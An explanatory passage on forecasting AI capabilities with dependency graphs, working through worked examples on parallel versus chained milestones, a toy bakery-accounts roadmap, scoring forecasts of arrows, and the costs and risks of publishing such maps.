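Algebra requires a system to bind variables, which means attaching a symbol to a value and continuing to use it correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so it behaves as if it can bind variables, and it clearly has two of the four dependent capabilities. But the experts were talking about the representations inside a network, which good answers don't reveal. Park and colleagues' image generator learned to control colour and size separately, a small example of the separation the experts wanted.

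This sign would have given little warning, because both scores rose to full marks between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone waiting for variable binding to arrive first would not have seen it do so. Larger scale and better training could also have improved all three directly, in which case the arrows are wrong even though the predicted capabilities arrived.

Flexible memory is the most informative case. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, yet METR put its time horizon on software tasks at more than three and a half hours. Such tasks can involve many steps before it is clear whether a system has succeeded, which is part of what the experts meant by slow feedback. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so this is only partial success, but a capability that supposedly depended on flexible memory had advanced a long way without it. Models probably used their long context windows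 instead. Later models may store memories better, and flexible memory would then look like an achieved milestone, but this would not show that long tasks had needed it.

The evidence from 2026 on positing unobservables is mixed. The best model in Surge AI's simulated shop completed most of its tasks, but even strong models sometimes misread what a customer wanted. Causal reasoning is also uneven. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed sensible research but read too much into weak results. Both capabilities are partly present, so the order in which they arrived can't confirm or refute the arrow.

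None of these results strictly contradicts Cremer and Whittlestone's map, because an arrow in it means only that progress on one capability makes progress on another more likely. Such arrows are a reasonable way to start a discussion among experts, but testing a map requires arrows that evidence could show to be wrong.

### Working a forecast from a graph

The dates also depend on whether the arrows into a goal mean that every step is needed or that any one is enough. Suppose two steps lead to a goal, and each will take between one and five years, with every length in that range equally likely. Each takes three years on average. If the steps are independent, the earlier one finishes on average a third of the way through the range and the later one two-thirds of the way through. The mean time to reach the goal is therefore 1 + 4 × 2/3, or 3.67 years, if it needs both steps, and 1 + 4 × 1/3,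 or 2.33 years, if either is enough.

| How the steps combine | Time to the goal | Mean if independent | Mean if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts after A | A + B | 6 years | 6 years |
| The goal needs both, in parallel | max{A, B} | 3.67 years | 3 years |
| Either is enough | min{A, B} | 2.33 years | 3 years |

The same two estimates can therefore put the goal anywhere from 2.33 to 6 years away. A forecaster who assumes that one step must follow the other, when both could proceed in parallel, will predict a date that is 2.33 years too late on average.

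In the last column, the two steps always take the same time, perhaps because both depend on more computing power, so it makes no difference whether the goal requires one or both. Real capabilities probably fall between the two columns, since they share some causes but not all. Correlation doesn't change the mean time for the chain, but it makes very short and very long times more likely. The chance of completing both steps within three years rises from about 3% to 12.5%, because if one step is quick, the other will be too.

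The graph also shows how much warning a canary gives. If A must come before B, finishing A gives at least one year's notice of the goal, and three years' on average. If the goal needs both but A and B can proceed in parallel, the first to finish gives only 1.33 years' notice on average (3.67 − 2.33), and sometimes almost none. If their completion times are perfectly correlated, both finish together and there is no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some delay between milestones, and suggest adding timing estimates to future graphs.

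### A small roadmap with tasks, arrows and jobs

The bakery's accounts illustrate how a roadmap can combine task families, dependencies and occupations. The roadmap's nodes are reading documents (R), matching records (M), telephoning (P) and closing the accounts (C). Each node should first pass the test for a task family. If matching invoices and checking expense claims fail this test together, matching should be split into two nodes. The arrows are still R → M → C and P → C.

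The weights come from occupations. For example, a town might have 60 bookkeepers and 40 receptionists who all work the same hours. The entry for closing the accounts covers only the work that remains after reading, matching and telephoning.

| Task family | Bookkeepers' time | Receptionists' time | Share of all hours | Share including everything downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 20% | 10% | 16% | 49% |
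| Matching records | 40% | 0% | 24% | 33% |
| Telephoning | 15% | 70% | 37% | 46% |
| Closing the accounts | 15% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Other work | 10% | 20% | 14% | – |

Reading, matching and telephoning each have one outgoing arrow, so ranking them requires the weights. Reading takes only 16% of the hours, but the tasks that need it bring its total to 49%. Telephoning has a similar total, but most of it comes from the receptionists' own calls. A government concerned about receptionists' jobs should therefore watch progress in telephoning, even if it never leads to automated bookkeeping.

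Some hours count toward more than one entry in the last column, so the entries don't add up to 100%. The weights also measure time, not importance. Closing the accounts, for example, takes only 9% of the hours but is a weak link.

Each arrow needs an experiment and a result that would count against it.

| Arrow | What to give the system | Result that would count against a strict need |
|---|---|---|
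| R → M | Typed copies of the documents | Systems that fail the reading test match the original documents correctly |
| M → C | A correct set of matches | Systems that fail at matching still close the accounts |
| P → C | Notes of the suppliers' answers | Systems that can't telephone close the accounts by email |

If systems succeed once they are given a missing part, the lack of that part was holding them back. If they still fail, the problem is probably in the later task or in combining the parts. Adams and colleagues suggested a similar method for another purpose, which was to let researchers study higher abilities without waiting for the lower ones. In their virtual classroom, hidden human helpers could handle speech and gesture recognition.

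### Scoring an arrow

Forecasters can also score an arrow by predicting how likely the dependent capability is to arrive before the one it depends on. They must fix the tests and pass marks beforehand, and the arrow must mean that one capability requires the other. For example, Ana believes that closing the accounts requires making phone calls. She gives a 3% chance that the ability to close the accounts will arrive first, to allow for errors in the tests. Ben thinks the two abilities are unrelated and gives a 35% chance.

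A common way to score these forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if closing arrives first and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| What happens | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chance that Ana's view is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoning arrives first | 0.001 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Closing the accounts arrives first | 0.94 | 0.42 | 8% |

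The last column compares how well each view predicted the result. If telephoning arrives first, for example, the chance that Ana is right becomes 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.65), or 60%. A single arrival in the expected order is therefore weak evidence for an arrow, but a reversal is strong evidence against it. If ten similar arrows all held and their results were independent, the odds in favour of Ana's kind of map over Ben's would be about 55 to 1.

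A third forecaster, Carla, thinks closing the accounts is harder than telephoning but doesn't depend on it. She gives a reversal only a 5% chance. If telephoning arrives first, Ana's and Carla's forecasts both do well, so the result hardly distinguishes between their views. The experiment with the suppliers' answers can, because Ana expects the answers to help systems that otherwise couldn't get them, whereas Carla expects little improvement. Forecasts take less work than experiments and can cover the whole map, but they need support from experiments like this one wherever difficulty alone would produce the same order as a dependency.

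Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting has too few resolved forecasts to show which methods are well calibrated. They recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and conditional questions about how progress would change under different investment or policies. A dependency graph is a good source of both kinds of question. They also want governments to set triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. A graph can make such a trigger more precise by showing which forecast dates for later milestones should change.

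### Costs and mistakes

Even a modest map takes a lot of work. Thirty-four milestones form 561 pairs, so a group of 25 experts that spent one minute on each pair would need more than nine hours, or about 234 hours of expert time in total. Doubling the number of milestones would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. Experts can dismiss many pairs at a glance, but they would need much longer for the difficult ones. Training experiments cost far more than discussion.

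It makes sense to start with the arrows that would change the forecast most. If systems can already read the bakery's documents, the arrow from reading to matching no longer affects any future date, but the arrow from telephoning to closing the accounts might. Suppose matching and telephoning will each arrive independently in one to five years, and closing the accounts will follow as soon as its requirements are met. The mean time until systems can close the accounts is 3.67 years if they need both abilities, but three years if they can use email instead of the telephone. Testing that arrow could therefore move the forecast by eight months.

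Asking more experts helps less than it seems to, because they read the same papers and can make the same mistakes. If the errors of 25 experts correlate at 0.5, their average is about as precise as the average of two independent experts. This is a good reason to include people from different fields, as Cremer and Whittlestone recommend, although outsiders may know less about what current systems can do. A larger and more varied group may also find it harder to agree on a single graph. One solution is to keep two rival maps and score both, instead of voting for one, which would hide the disagreement.

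Experts can also leave requirements or alternative routes out of a map. Suppose a goal seems to need two parallel steps, each lasting one to five years, so that the mean time to reach it is 3.67 years. If experts have overlooked a third, similar requirement, the true mean is four years. If they have overlooked an alternative route that takes one to five years and avoids both steps, the true mean is 2.67 years. Missing the route makes the forecast wrong by a year, compared with only four months for missing the requirement. GoodAI's flying child and the use of long context windows in place of memory are reasons to take missing routes seriously.

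### When a map speeds up development

A good map of what holds AI back also helps researchers decide what to work on next. GoodAI published its framework for this purpose. It hoped to divide the open problems among research groups, and proposed a competition with a multimillion-dollar prize for progress on gradual learning. Cremer and Whittlestone want to give society more time to prepare, but acknowledge that their method might speed up progress by improving the field's research plans. They still think informing the public is likely to do more good than harm.

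How much publicizing a map speeds up progress depends on how the steps are connected. Suppose a goal requires two parallel steps that each take one to five years, and publicity shortens one of them to one to three years. That step finishes a year sooner on average, but the goal is reached only six months sooner, because the other step often finishes later. If the steps form a chain, the goal is reached a full year sooner. The milestones most worth monitoring, those that many others depend on, are therefore often the ones where extra investment would speed up progress the most.

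Large companies probably gain less from a public map than governments do, since their researchers already choose projects according to their own ideas of what depends on what. This argument is weaker for experimental results, because a finding that one kind of practice makes a dangerous capability much easier to learn would be useful to any developer. Mapmakers could reduce the risk by publishing the milestones, pass marks and forecasts, while sharing the training details only with people who need them to check the dependencies.
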